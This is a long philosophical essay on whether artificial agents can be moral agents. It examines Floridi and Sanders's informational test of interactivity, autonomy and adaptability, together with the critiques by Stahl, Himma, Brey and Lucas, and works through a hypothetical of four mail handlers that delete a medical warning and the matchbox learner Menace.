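# Information processing and moral agency: whether artificial agents can be moral agents

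## What is being asked when we ask whether a machine is a moral agent

A moral agent is something that can itself act in morally right or wrong ways. The usual example is an ordinary adult, and Western philosophy has mostly applied the term only to human beings. Some philosophers now ask whether certain machines are moral agents too, because computer systems can act without anyone steering them at each step. In an influential paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders argued that some are, and that moral agency does not require free will, mental states or responsibility for what one does. Such views appeal partly because people and machines both seem to take in information and act on it. Whether this similarity is enough depends on what "agent" and "moral agent" mean, and philosophers and engineers use both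 terms in several ways.

### An earthquake, a toddler, a dog and an adult

An earthquake that brings down a house and kills the family inside is an agent in the widest sense of the word, something that acts on its surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* observes that agents in this sense are "virtually everywhere", since any two things in a causal relation act on each other. But nobody thinks the earthquake did wrong. Floridi and Sanders's *Artificial Evil* explains the traditional distinction between moral evil, such as war and torture, which is the product of human agency, and natural evil, such as earthquakes, floods and famine.

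A toddler who notices a cup, wants to see it fall, and pushes it off a table is an agent in a sense that an earthquake is not. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) accepts that toddlers are agents in this sense but denies that they are moral agents, because they lack moral concepts such as wrongness. If the cup hits her baby brother, the toddler has caused an injury but is not morally responsible for it, meaning that she is not a fitting target of praise or blame for what she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses the example of a young child to show that causing an outcome is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it.

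The toddler is still a moral patient, which means that others can wrong or benefit her in a way that matters morally for her own sake. Her brother, who can hardly act at all, is one too. Some writers on computing use "patient" more loosely, for any person, group or thing that an act affects, and in that sense the cup is also a patient.

Philosophers disagree about whether dogs are moral agents. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, counts dogs as agents and trees as non-agents, since growing leaves is not an act. But he ties moral agency to accountability under moral standards, which requires free choice and knowledge of right and wrong, and he thinks that only people can deliberate on reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* notes that we praise a loyal pet, although we could not blame one. Floridi and Sanders do call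 dogs moral agents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). They compare a search-and-rescue dog that saves a life with a dog that wrecks someone's property. Both count as moral agents for them because each is the source of a morally significant act and can be rewarded or corrected by its owner, though they agree that we do not generally hold dogs responsible. The two sides could agree on every fact about a dog and still disagree about whether to call it a moral agent.

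Normal adults are uncontroversial examples of moral agents. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, describes a man who finds a wallet, weighs moral and non-moral considerations, judges that he ought to hand it to the police, forms the intention and does so. But moral agents are not to blame for every bad effect they cause. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has a good excuse if he had no reason to expect it.

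### Acting because of beliefs, desires and intentions

Unlike the earthquake, the man with the wallet acts for a reason. Most philosophers of action start from this idea, which comes largely from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On the account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the standard theory, an event is an intentional action when the right mental states cause it in the right way. These states make the act sensible from the agent's own point of view, and are typically a desire for some end, a belief about how to reach it, and an intention. In Brey's examples, John drinks milk because he fears that he is dehydrating and believes that milk will help. If he blinks because sand has blown into his eye, that is mere behaviour, and no belief or desire of his explains it. Actions also have effects that nobody intended, as when someone turns on a light and thereby alerts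 a burglar.

The words "in the right way" rule out cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and forms the intention to loosen his grip. The intention so unnerves him that his hand slips. His intention caused the right movement, yet he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what went wrong in the causal chain.

The standard for agency is much lower in computing. An artificial agent is a built system, such as a program, a robot or a language model with access to software tools, that acts on its surroundings without step-by-step human control. Semler notes that talk of agency in AI tends to reflect the range of sophisticated tasks a system can perform, and the label alone does not imply that the system has beliefs or desires. The meaning of "autonomy" also differs between fields. Engineers use it to mean working for long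 periods in unpredictable conditions without a human in the loop, while moral philosophers usually mean acting from thoughts and motives that are authentically one's own.

Whether an artificial agent could also be an agent on the standard account depends on what it takes to have a belief. If, as Daniel Dennett proposed, it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs wherever doing so successfully predicts behaviour, there is no obvious obstacle. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states that really represent the world, which makes the answer far from clear. Weaker accounts of agency do not settle the matter either. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a minimal kind of agency that needs no mental representation, and they find it in bacteria. But they require an agent to maintain itself through metabolism, which rules out present machines. On other minimal accounts,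 goal-directed behaviour is enough, so simple reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and reward, count as agents.

### Several meanings of "moral agent"

Being an agent in any of these senses is at most the first step towards being a moral agent, and definitions of moral agency vary. Semler calls the concept slippery and collects several definitions. Haksar defines moral agents as those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality, and adds that they have duties, are accountable, and are open to praise and blame, without saying whether a moral agent needs all of these. For Watson, moral agents can act effectively and competently in moral matters. Arpaly asks what makes a particular act deserve praise or blame and leaves moral agency itself undefined. Semler defines a moral agent as "a genuine source of moral action", meaning an entity that can act from moral reasons and be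 morally responsible.

In a normal adult these features come together, so we rarely have to choose between them in everyday talk, but in other cases some are present without the others. A program might give sound advice on every ethical dilemma that people put to it, and its users may still find it absurd to blame the program when it errs. A selfish and tactless man is bad at moral judgement, yet he has duties and we blame him for neglecting them. The rescue dog is the source of a good act but has no duties. The phrase "source of moral action" also has more than one meaning, since Semler's source must be able to act from moral reasons, whereas for Floridi and Sanders it is enough that the entity performs actions "for good or evil".

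Someone who asks whether a machine is a moral agent may want to know whether it has obligations, whether to blame it, whether to trust its judgement, or whether it was the source of a harm, and answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

### The argument from shared information processing

The thought that people and machines are alike in handling information can be set out as an argument:

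1. People acquire information and act on it, and others can describe and process them as information.
2. Some artificial agents also acquire information and act on it, and others can describe and process them as information.
3. Moral agency requires nothing more than this.
4. Therefore those artificial agents are moral agents.

The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. The premise about people adds only persuasive force, through the inference that since people are moral agents and operate this way, operating this way must be what makes them moral agents. That inference fails. People and bronze statues both have weight, but nobody concludes that weight is what matters about people. A similarity between two things is a reason to treat them alike only if the similarity is relevant.

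Premise 2 is easy to grant on a modest reading of "information". A booking system acquires data and acts on them, and even the earthquake can be described and processed as information, since seismologists turn it into data. The argument therefore depends mainly on premise 3. Floridi and Sanders require more than information processing, since an agent must also change its state without a stimulus and change its own rules. They agree with premise 3 that moral agency does not need a mind, and they acknowledge what they call the "cost" of a larger class of moral agents.

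Critics of premise 3 say that it makes the definition of moral agency too thin. A definition is too thin if it includes cases that we need to tell apart for its purpose. For example, if a pharmacist defined "medicine" as any substance that affects the body, the term would cover arsenic and bread as well as aspirin. That definition might help a chemist list active substances, but it would be useless for filling prescriptions.

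Brey applies a similar standard to moral agency. A concept is a good one, he argues, if it highlights important aspects of a thing without obscuring other important ones. He mainly criticises the view, defended by Powers and Johnson among others, that all technological artefacts can be moral agents. On their account, a speed bump is a moral agent because its designers designed it to slow cars and it enforces a moral rule, whereas a pothole with the same effect is not. Brey grants that this brings out something real about how objects shape conduct. But grouping a speed bump with a police officer who waves drivers down hides the fact that we can argue with the officer, ask for his reasons and blame him, while we can only build, alter or remove the speed bump.

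A definition can be too thin only for some purpose, so defenders of a broad definition have a reply. Floridi and Sanders want to be able to evaluate and correct software whose bad behaviour nobody can trace to a responsible human, and that may not require knowing whether the software has a mind. A definition can also be too narrow. Brey's "standard conception" requires moral reasoning, an obligation to behave morally, and responsibility, and he finds it clear that only rational adult humans meet it. If we build a description of adult humans into the definition, we exclude machines before examining any. Semler warns against this when she insists that beings like us might not be the only ones to qualify. Both defenders and opponents of premise 3 need to argue which further features matter and why.

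### Four mail handlers

In all four versions of a story, a hospital learns that a medicine is dangerous for a woman recovering from an operation, and emails to tell her to stop taking it. Whatever handles her mail deletes the warning before she sees it, so she keeps taking the pills and becomes seriously ill.

- A fixed-rule filter deletes the message because it contains the name of a drug. A programmer wrote that rule to keep out advertisements.
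- A learning filter deletes it after adjusting itself to thousands of messages that she had marked as junk, many of them from online pharmacies. Nobody wrote the rule that it now applies.
- A language-model agent, which has permission to read, delete and send her mail, deletes it after she has asked it to clear out routine notices. Before doing so it generates a sentence that classes the warning as routine.
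- A human secretary, with the same instruction, glances at the message, takes it for a routine notice and deletes it.

The harm is the same in each case, and all four handlers took in information and acted on it. Read literally, premise 3 makes all four moral agents, including the filter that only matches words. Floridi and Sanders would exclude that filter because it cannot change its own rules. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to them, also excludes it, on the grounds that, from the designer's point of view, a system that runs on an unmodifiable table of instructions is not a moral agent and its designer bears full responsibility. The same paper asks whether a system that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. The learning filter is a very modest example of a system that changes its own programming.

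According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses of moral responsibility share at least three conditions: a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and consider the consequences, and freedom to choose. All four handlers meet the causal condition. The secretary also knows what a medical warning is for, and nobody forced him to hurry. How much we blame him still depends on the details. If the hospital put "Newsletter" in the subject line, he has some excuse. If he read the warning and deleted it out of spite, he did something far worse than make a mistake, even though the harm is the same. The fixed-rule filter has no reasons that could change our judgment in this way, because it only checks whether the word is present.

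The language-model agent is harder to classify. The woman could have typed an objection and perhaps got a different result, so Brey's contrast between arguing with a person and rebuilding a speed bump does not clearly separate the cases. The agent also produced text that reads like a reason. On the standard account of action, however, a reason must be a state that causes the act in the right way, and a sentence on a screen is at best evidence of such a state. If the secretary did wrong and the fixed-rule filter did not, some difference between them must explain why, and it is an open question whether the language-model agent is like the secretary or the filter in that respect.

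## In what sense people and machines both process information

The claim that people and machines handle information alike combines three claims: both take information in, both give information out, and others can treat both as information. Luciano Floridi's work on information ethics, the study of moral questions about information, offers a convenient way to separate these claims. *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* describes an agent deciding what to do, who uses some information as a resource, generates other information as a product, and in doing so affects an informational environment, which Floridi calls the target. He introduced the division to sort moral problems such as plagiarism and privacy, but he finds it too simple for that purpose because one thing can fall under two headings. Iago's testimony, for example, is a product when Iago gives it and a resource when Othello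 relies on it. The division still helps in comparing a person with a program, because they are alike in a different way under each heading.

### Taking information in

People need information to act well. Floridi points out that we expect a moral agent to find out what she can before she decides, and that her responsibility tends to increase with how much she knows. If the secretary who deleted the hospital's warning had heard on the radio that morning that the medicine was dangerous, we would blame him more. People also sometimes choose to know less. An examiner may mark papers without seeing the names because she understands how they might sway her.

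The fixed-rule filter, which only matches words, takes in the same email as the secretary. We can say that the filter received information, but we mean only that data changed its state, much as a coin changes the state of a vending machine. When we say that a person received information, we usually mean that they now have content that means something to them, for example that a medicine is dangerous and someone must stop taking it.

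A system can process information in one of these two senses without processing it in the other. Brey (2008), in *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, gives the example of tree rings. To learn from the rings in a trunk that the tree is fifty years old, an observer must already have the concepts of a tree, a ring and time. Brey sees no reason to think that a Martian would get the same information from the trunk. A scanner could count the rings and print "50" without having any of these concepts.

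Floridi's remark about responsibility makes sense only for content that the agent understands. The learning filter has processed thousands more messages than the fixed-rule filter, but that alone gives us no reason to blame it more. This is a problem for the argument from shared information processing. If "information" means data that change a system's state, people and filters both process it, but so do vending machines, and it is hard to see how this could be enough for moral agency. If it means content that the system understands, the similarity would matter much more, but we would need to show that machines have such content.

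### Stahl on data and meaning

In *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), Bernd Stahl argued that computers lack information in the sense of data with meaning, a definition common in information systems textbooks. Anyone who acts morally, or reflects on whether an act was right, needs information in this sense about the facts, the relevant norms and the likely outcomes. Computers process data without capturing what the data mean, so Stahl concluded that in their current form they can be moral agents in at most a very basic sense.

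To give computers the best chance of counting as moral agents, Stahl considers only cognitivist ethics, meaning theories on which moral statements can be true or false. He does so because clear rules and true premises seem to suit a machine. A utilitarian, who thinks that we should maximise total well-being, might welcome a computer that can add up benefits faster than any human. A follower of Kant might program it to check whether a rule of conduct would defeat itself if everyone followed it, as a general practice of lying would. Since computers have no emotions, they might also be more impartial than we are. But Stahl does not count a machine as moral merely because it increases well-being by working, since a water tap does that too and he doubts that it is useful to call a tap moral.

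Stahl's main example is a man who pushes an old lady off the pavement into the road. We cannot judge the act without knowing more. He may have been saving her from a reckless skater, she may have asked him to do it, or he may have wanted a lorry to hit her. It could also matter whether a bird startled him or whether he had taken drugs. Every situation involves an endless number of facts, and Stahl holds that no algorithm can decide in advance which of them are relevant. He thinks people can tell which facts matter because they are in the situation and know what it means, but that a computer cannot.

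To avoid a dispute about what meaning is, Stahl turned to the Moral Turing Test, which Allen and colleagues had proposed in 2000. An interrogator discusses morality with a hidden human and a hidden machine. If the interrogator cannot identify the machine more often than chance, the machine counts as a moral agent by this criterion. Stahl thought a computer was unlikely to pass any time soon. He also thought that passing would be little evidence of how the machine behaves, since someone can argue well about ethics and still act badly.

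That forecast came long before today's language models, and the reason he gave for it looks much weaker now. If you tell a current model that you pushed an old lady into the road, it will usually ask why, and it can list many of the circumstances Stahl lists. Nobody had to write a rule for which facts about old ladies and lorries are relevant. It is therefore much harder now to argue that machines cannot pick out what matters in a described situation.

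Stahl follows Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in its use, and concludes that a computer would have to take part in using and developing a language to understand it. This leads to a circle, because understanding moral conversation and taking part in it each require the other. Children enter the circle by growing up among other people. Stahl suggests that a machine would have to do something similar, with a body, emotions, an ability to learn, and equal standing with others.

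A defender of language models could reply that they learn from an enormous record of people using words, and that people now talk with them every day. If meaning is use, this looks like at least some participation. Stahl would presumably answer that learning from a record of other people's lives is no substitute for sharing in them. Humans acquire meaning through bodies and upbringing, but this does not show that nothing could acquire it in another way, and Stahl does not claim that it does. He limits his conclusion to the computers of his time and says it would be difficult to prove that machines will never understand meaning. His paper therefore gives us a good reason not to infer understanding from data processing, but a much weaker reason to think that machines lack it.

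### Giving information out

People produce information when they testify, promise, advertise, gossip or lie. Many of the moral problems Floridi lists under this heading, such as libel, plagiarism and propaganda, involve someone making a claim that we can hold them to. The boy who cried wolf did wrong because he wanted the villagers to believe something he knew was false.

A program can produce false output, and so can a fuel gauge stuck at "full". A driver who runs out of petrol because of the gauge may be angry, but she would not accuse it of lying. The phrase "producing information" covers both a person's lie and the gauge's false reading.

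The sentence the language-model agent generates to classify the warning as routine falls somewhere in between. If the secretary had written the same sentence in a log, he would have made a claim, and we could ask him what led him to think so. We can ask the agent too, and it will generate an answer. Whether the agent's sentence or its answer is a claim in the way the secretary's is depends partly on the earlier question of whether the words mean anything to the agent.

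Outputs do not need meaning to have effects. A false statement can do as much harm when no one intended it as when it is a lie, and deleting an email has the same effect whoever or whatever does it. The fixed-rule filter and the secretary are most alike in this respect, because both changed what the woman knew about her medicine.

### People and programs as information

Floridi's third heading, information as a target, covers acts that affect an informational environment, such as breaching someone's privacy, burning a library or spreading a computer virus. He discusses a hacker who breaks into a system and defends himself by saying he did not use what he found. Floridi thinks this defence fails because the unauthorised access is itself the wrong.

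Here the hacker acts, and the people whose files he reads are acted on. In the mail story, the hospital keeps a file on the woman, and her email provider may keep another. A program can also be acted on, since someone can copy, alter or delete its code. But in ordinary cases others process a record of the woman, and changing the date of birth in her file would not change her age.

Floridi wants to go further than this, and three of his terms are important here. The *infosphere* is the whole environment of informational entities, together with their properties, processes and relations, though it is easily mistaken for the internet. In *Understanding Information Ethics*, Floridi (2009) corrects a commentator who treated it as a social or economic space, explaining that it is another way of speaking of Being, that is, of everything there is. Agents are part of the infosphere too, so the woman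 who was using and producing information is also something that others can describe informationally.

An *information object* is anything at all, described as a package of data and operations. The data give its identity, attributes and current state, and the operations fix how it reacts to what happens to it. Floridi borrows the model from object-oriented programming, in which software is built from such packages. *There's something about Mary*, Himma's 2004 critique, quotes Floridi's example of a pawn in chess. The pawn's data include its colour and position, and its operations include moving forward one square and capturing diagonally. A good player does not care whether the pawn is made of wood or ivory, or whether a bottle top has replaced it.

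An *inforg*, short for informational organism, is a living thing understood in this way, and Floridi uses the word for people as they meet online. He places this view in a history of humbling discoveries. Copernicus showed that we are not at the centre of the universe, Darwin that we are not separate from other animals, and Freud that our minds are not transparent to us. Floridi associates Alan Turing with a fourth revolution, in which we are coming to see ourselves as informational entities among many others, "significantly but not dramatically different from smart, engineered artefacts".

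Floridi describes both people and machines as information objects, but this likeness depends on which features he chooses to observe. He calls such a choice a level of abstraction, and the one he chooses fits everything. He compares it with describing the universe chemically, so that a person is 70 per cent water and 30 per cent something else. That description is accurate, but a cucumber is mostly water too, and a description that leaves out most of the differences between two things will always make them look alike. Floridi is also open about changing the meaning of "information" here, from meaningful content to the things themselves. In this sense a stone is an information object, although it neither takes in nor gives out any message.

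### Five ways agents and patients could relate

If others can describe and process something as information, this tells us about what they can do to it. At most, then, it could show that the thing is a moral patient. To get from there to moral agency we would need to know how the two categories are related. Floridi and Sanders, in their 2004 paper on artificial agents, define moral agents as everything that can in principle be a source of moral action, and moral patients as everything that can in principle receive it. They distinguish five possibilities:

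- All agents are patients, and all patients are agents.
- All agents are patients, but some patients are not agents.
- All patients are agents, but some agents are not patients.
- Some things are both, some are only agents, and some are only patients.
- Nothing is both.

They regard the idea that nothing is both a moral agent and a moral patient as utterly unrealistic, since ordinary adults can both do wrong and suffer it. They also give little credit to the two views on which some agents are not patients. Such an agent would affect the world without being affected by it, like Aristotle's God, although an unfeeling machine might be a more ordinary example. The two serious options left are that agents and patients are exactly the same things, or that agents are a smaller group among the patients. The second fits what most people think about toddlers, who can be wronged but aren't yet morally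 responsible for what they do.

Floridi holds that everything that exists, including a stone, is a moral patient. His definition of a moral agent, however, requires abilities that stones lack, such as changing the rules by which they operate. On his theory, therefore, only a small group of moral patients are also moral agents, and knowing that a machine is an information object is not enough to tell whether it is one of them.

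### Does everything deserve some respect?

Floridi's claim that everything is a moral patient is itself controversial. He holds that every information object has some moral worth simply because it exists, though this worth may be minimal and other considerations can override it. Destroying or corrupting an information object is, in his view, an evil that moral agents have a duty to avoid where they can. He calls this evil entropy, though he does not mean the entropy of physics. He does not think this duty makes it wrong to cull animals or requires us to put wolves on a vegetarian diet.

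Floridi argues that it is arbitrary to deny moral worth to anything that exists. Ethics once covered only citizens, then all human beings, and later, for many philosophers, animals, plants and whole ecosystems. He sees no reason to count living things but exclude things that merely exist. Another of his arguments, which Himma examines at length, concerns Mary, a baby born brain-dead. Most of us feel that we owe her body some respect, although she cannot reason, feel or live. Floridi concludes that we owe her this respect because she is an information object, since no theory that bases moral worth on reason, feeling or life can explain it.

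Himma makes several objections to these arguments. Philosophers have extended moral concern to more things in the past, but this does not show that they should do so again, and many people still reject the earlier extensions. We may owe Mary's body respect for other reasons, either because we respect the person she was or could have been or, on some religious views, because God created her. Being an information object cannot explain why we treat her body with more respect than a rock, because a rock is equally an information object. If all information objects deserved respect, we would also owe some to nuclear weapons and heaps of garbage. If a woman died childless, a description of the son she might have had would also define an information object, so he too would deserve respect. Himma says that he would sooner give up the belief that we owe Mary's body respect than accept these conclusions.

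Himma also argues that Floridi confuses Mary with a description of her. He takes an information object to be a set of propositions, an abstract thing like a number. Unlike a body, a set of propositions cannot be destroyed, so nobody could break a law against destroying information objects. This objection depends on how we read Floridi, and I think Floridi's own words favour another reading. Floridi writes of interpreting people and stones informationally and defines destruction as the annihilation of the object, which suggests that he means the person or the stone under a certain description. Himma considers this reading but replies that it does not fit Floridi's formal definition. The objection about rocks and nuclear weapons holds on either reading, and Floridi accepts its consequence for stones.

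Brey is more sympathetic. He agrees that some moral patients are not human, and he finds it plausible that some are inanimate. But he thinks two steps in Floridi's reasoning fail. First, we can owe something respect even if it has no worth of its own. We respect a flag because of what it stands for, and a neighbour's belongings for the neighbour's sake. Second, even if rocks and old works of art did have worth of their own, they might have it for different reasons, so it would not follow that everything has it for the same reason.

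Brey also argues that the theory gives everything equal worth, so that a human being and a vat of toxic waste, as information objects, have the same claim on us. Floridi denies that he treats people as no more important than stones or files. He says that once we have considered what all things share, we can bring in other levels of abstraction to deal with more human-centred values. Brey foresees this answer and replies that any additional worth would then come from outside information ethics. Himma agrees, and adds that those who reject information ethics can appeal to the same sources of worth. Their point seems right to me. If a person matters more than a vat of waste because she can think and suffer, it is not clear what her being an information object adds.

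Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, rejects the theory at an earlier point. He argues that things have value only in relation to beings who evaluate them, not as a property of their own. Floridi asks in response whether evaluating might be a way of recognising value that is already there, and whether a person whom nobody valued would have no value. The second question is difficult for Capurro's view as it applies to people, but it gives no reason to think that a speck of dust has value when nobody cares about it.

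In a 2009 reply to the commentator Vaccaro, Floridi also clarified his theory in a way that bears on Himma's and Brey's complaints. He wants to change the level at which we describe all agents and patients, so that we interpret humans, animals, companies and engineered things informationally. He says it is a mistake to think he is adding digital things to the existing list of people and animals, and he admits that a sceptic will find his actual proposal even less credible.

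The clarification answers the complaint that Floridi hands out moral worth to strange new items one after another, but not Brey's question of why a description that fits everything should give anything worth. Floridi says we should ask whether adopting the description helps us in ethics, and he believes it does. But a description can be useful for purposes such as thinking about privacy or the care of digital archives without showing that the things it fits have moral worth.

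### From information to agency

Even if Floridi is right about moral worth, his view would only give artificial agents the same status as stones and paintings. Himma makes this point in a note on Floridi's claim that information objects "can be moral agents". Himma thinks Floridi can only mean that we can correctly interpret a moral agent as an information object. That is true but trivial, because we can interpret a rock the same way, and a rock is not a moral agent. Himma allows that an extraordinarily sophisticated computer might be conscious and so count as a moral agent, but he says this would have nothing to do with its corresponding to an information object.

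A system's output matters more to a case for agency. A system must affect something to be the source of a good or bad effect, and all four mail handlers do. Taking in information also seems necessary, because a system that could not register its surroundings could not respond to them. If that information also means something to the system, we can begin to ask whether it understood what it was doing, which is much of what we want to know when we decide whether to blame the secretary. Floridi's definition of a moral agent does not require the information to mean anything to the system, because his tests concern how a system changes its state and its rules.

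## How the informational test for agents works

The test for agents in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* has three conditions: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Whether a system meets them depends on the level of abstraction at which we describe it, so the paper also gives a method for making that level explicit. Floridi and Sanders doubt that anyone will find a definition of "agent" that works regardless of what we observe, and they compare this to the difficulty Alan Turing faced in defining "intelligence". Turing chose one situation, a typed conversation, and asked what a machine would have to do there to count as intelligent.

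### Choosing what to observe

The method comes from computer science, and Floridi and Sanders (2004) define its terms in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*. A *typed variable* is a name together with the set of values it can take. It becomes an *observable* when we also state which feature of a thing it represents. For example, two researchers might both use a variable *h*, whose values are numbers, for people's height. If one measures in feet and the other in metres, they assign different numbers to the same person, so they have the same typed variable but different observables. A *level of abstraction*, the choice of which features to observe, is a finite set of one or more observables.

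The right level depends on what we want to do. A wine taster records sweetness, acidity and colour, while a buyer needs the region, supplier and price. Neither description is the only correct one, but the buyer could not place an order from the taster's notes.

A set of observables allows some combinations of values that never occur. If we record the colours of four traffic lights at a crossing, the possible combinations include all four being green, so a model of the crossing also needs a rule that excludes this. Floridi and Sanders call such a rule the system's *behaviour* at that level of abstraction.

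Leaving features out can also make an orderly process look random. Suppose we could see which column of a chessboard each piece stood on, but not which row. A rook moving up its column would appear to stay still, and captures would seem to happen by chance. If we combined this view with one that showed only the rows, we could recover the whole game.

### States, transitions and the three conditions

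Once we have chosen a level, the state of a system is the set of values its observables have at a given moment. Any change in those values is a *transition*. A transition is *external* if it takes input from the surroundings or produces output, and *internal* if it does neither.

The same change can be internal at one level and external at another. Someone who records only a car's speed will see it accelerate to 60 miles per hour for no apparent reason, which makes the acceleration an internal transition. If they also record the position of the accelerator pedal, the acceleration is a response to input.

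Floridi and Sanders use these terms to define their three conditions:

- **Interactivity:** the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without this being a direct response to interaction. It therefore needs at least two states and some internal transitions.
- **Adaptability:** the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

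To show what each condition adds, Floridi and Sanders imagine watching various things through an ordinary video camera for about thirty seconds. A rock meets none of the conditions when observed this way. It reflects light and erodes, but the camera cannot show the reflection as an interaction, and thirty seconds is too short to show the erosion. A swinging pendulum is autonomous, since it keeps changing position although we see nothing act on it, but it does not interact with anything in view. A postbox is interactive because it takes in letters, but it does nothing by itself. A juggernaut, meaning a huge vehicle that crushes whatever is in its way, is interactive and autonomous, but it never changes how it moves. A person can meet all three, for example by pushing a door that will not open and then learning to pull it.

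Floridi and Sanders find it hard to think of anything that is adaptable at this level but neither interactive nor autonomous. Something adaptable and interactive but not autonomous is easier to imagine. For example, a vending machine that raised its price after every sale would change one of its own rules, but only when somebody bought something.

### A machine made of matchboxes

Their main example is Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, which Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads and described in 1961. Menace plays noughts and always goes first. It has a matchbox for each of the roughly 300 positions it can face on its turn, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random.

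After the game, the operator adjusts every box Menace used, at most five in all. If Menace lost, the operator permanently removes the bead for each move it made. If it drew, the operator replaces each of those beads with two of the same kind, and if it won, with four.

The effect is easy to calculate for the first move. Because the board is symmetrical, there are only three distinct openings: a corner, the middle of a side, and the centre. Suppose the first box starts with four beads for each, so that each opening has a 4/12 or 33% chance. If Menace opens in a corner, its chances in the next game are as follows.

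| Result of the game | Corner beads | All beads | Chance of a corner next time | Chance of each other opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3 | 11 | 27% | 36% |
| Draw | 5 | 13 | 38% | 31% |
| Win | 7 | 15 | 47% | 27% |

If Menace lost every game that it opened in a corner, the fourth such loss would remove the last corner bead and it would never open there again. The method is crude, because a good opening loses a bead even when a later blunder caused the loss. Over many games, though, moves that tend to lead to defeat disappear and better moves accumulate beads. Floridi and Sanders say that after enough games Menace can no longer make a losing move, and that the number of beads at the start affects only how fast it learns. This seems slightly too optimistic, since with only four beads per move a run of bad luck could eliminate a good move.

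### Menace at three levels

Suppose first that we watch Menace play a single game and see only the board and the result. At this level, Menace is interactive because it and its opponent respond to each other's moves. Floridi and Sanders also count it as autonomous, because nothing we can see determines which move it will make. But it is not adaptable, since we cannot tell from one game whether its way of playing changes.

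This is a generous use of "autonomous". Apart from its opening move, Menace moves only after its opponent has moved, so most of its changes of state are unpredictable responses to interaction. A roulette wheel also responds unpredictably when the croupier spins it, and we would not usually call it autonomous for that reason.

Now suppose we watch a whole tournament without seeing inside the boxes. At the start, Menace opens in a corner about a third of the time. After it wins with that opening, the chance rises to 47%, and over more games we can detect such changes statistically. Menace's rule for playing seems to have changed because of the games it has played. It is therefore adaptable as well as interactive and autonomous, so it is an agent at this level.

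Finally, suppose that we can look inside the matchboxes and read the instructions for using them. The chance of opening in a corner is the number of corner beads divided by the number of beads in the box. The win raises this chance from 4/12 to 7/15 by changing the number of beads, but the rule stays the same. Since the beads are now part of the state we observe, Floridi and Sanders conclude that Menace is not adaptable at this level and so is not an agent.

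### When the code is visible

Floridi and Sanders apply the same reasoning to a program that learns to filter unwanted email, much like the one that deleted the hospital's warning. For the woman who uses it, who sees which messages arrive and which disappear, the program is an agent. For an engineer who can read its code, it is not, because the code shows that it is following fixed rules. Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence. Most people cannot see the code of the software they use, and Floridi and Sanders think a level that conceals the code is appropriate in such cases.

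The same reasoning applies to any system whose rule changes with experience in some regular way. If we can observe the rule, we can treat it as part of the system's state and write a single fixed rule that updates everything together, as we did with the beads. So the system no longer counts as adaptable once we observe it in enough detail. This would include people if human learning follows regular laws. Floridi and Sanders mention the dispute between followers of Thomas Hobbes, who expect science to eventually model humans as automata, and critics who think this is impossible. If the followers of Hobbes are right, people are not agents at that level of detail either.

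Floridi and Sanders can reply that people would still be agents at the level of everyday life, and that a thing can, without contradiction, be an agent at one level but not at another, just as a passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the station. But if people would also fail the test under close enough observation, we cannot use a machine's visible code to show that it is less of an agent than we are.

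There is also some tension in how Floridi and Sanders treat visible rules. They note that if a system stores its rules as part of its observable state, its adaptability may follow from its interactivity and autonomy. Menace stores its rules this way, as beads, yet here being able to see them is what stops it from counting as adaptable. It is unclear when visible rules count for or against adaptability.

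A more practical difficulty arises if we use the test to find the source of a harm. Suppose the woman sues the company that made her filter, and the court orders it to hand over the code. The filter was an agent at the level available to the court before it received the code, but not at the level available afterwards, although neither the filter nor the deleted message has changed. It seems odd that whether an agent deleted her email should depend on what the company has disclosed.

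Part of this oddness disappears if we distinguish seeing the code from understanding it. Engineers can read every number in a large neural network they have built, but they often cannot tell from those numbers how it will respond to a new message, so they test it, just as we would watch Menace play. A level that leaves out the internal details can therefore be useful even to someone who has access to all of them. However, this defence requires changing the test, because Floridi and Sanders say a program is not adaptable if we observe that its rule is a consequence of its state, whether or not anyone can follow the details.

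### Lucas's criticism, and whether some levels are better than others

If whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, it matters who chooses the level and why. In *Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012), Richard Lucas argued that there are no natural levels of abstraction. He thought the level at which Floridi and Sanders look for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability was too artificial and too simple to be a natural characterisation of morality. He also criticised the three conditions and found the examples particularly problematic.

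One of those examples, SmartPaint, gives his complaint some support. This paint changes its electrical properties when the structure under it vibrates in a way that may lead to cracks. Floridi and Sanders say that if we observe the vibrations as well as the electrical properties, SmartPaint is an agent, because it adapts its state to the input. But adaptability was supposed to require a change in the system's rules, not just its state. If a change of state were enough, an ordinary light switch would be adaptable. Floridi and Sanders do add that SmartPaint stops being an agent if we include a model of how it works.

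In *Luciano Floridi's Philosophy of Technology*, which includes Lucas's chapter, Demir (2012) reports that Floridi thought the criticism rested on serious misunderstandings and was beyond repair. Demir himself thought it encouraged a closer look at Floridi's arguments.

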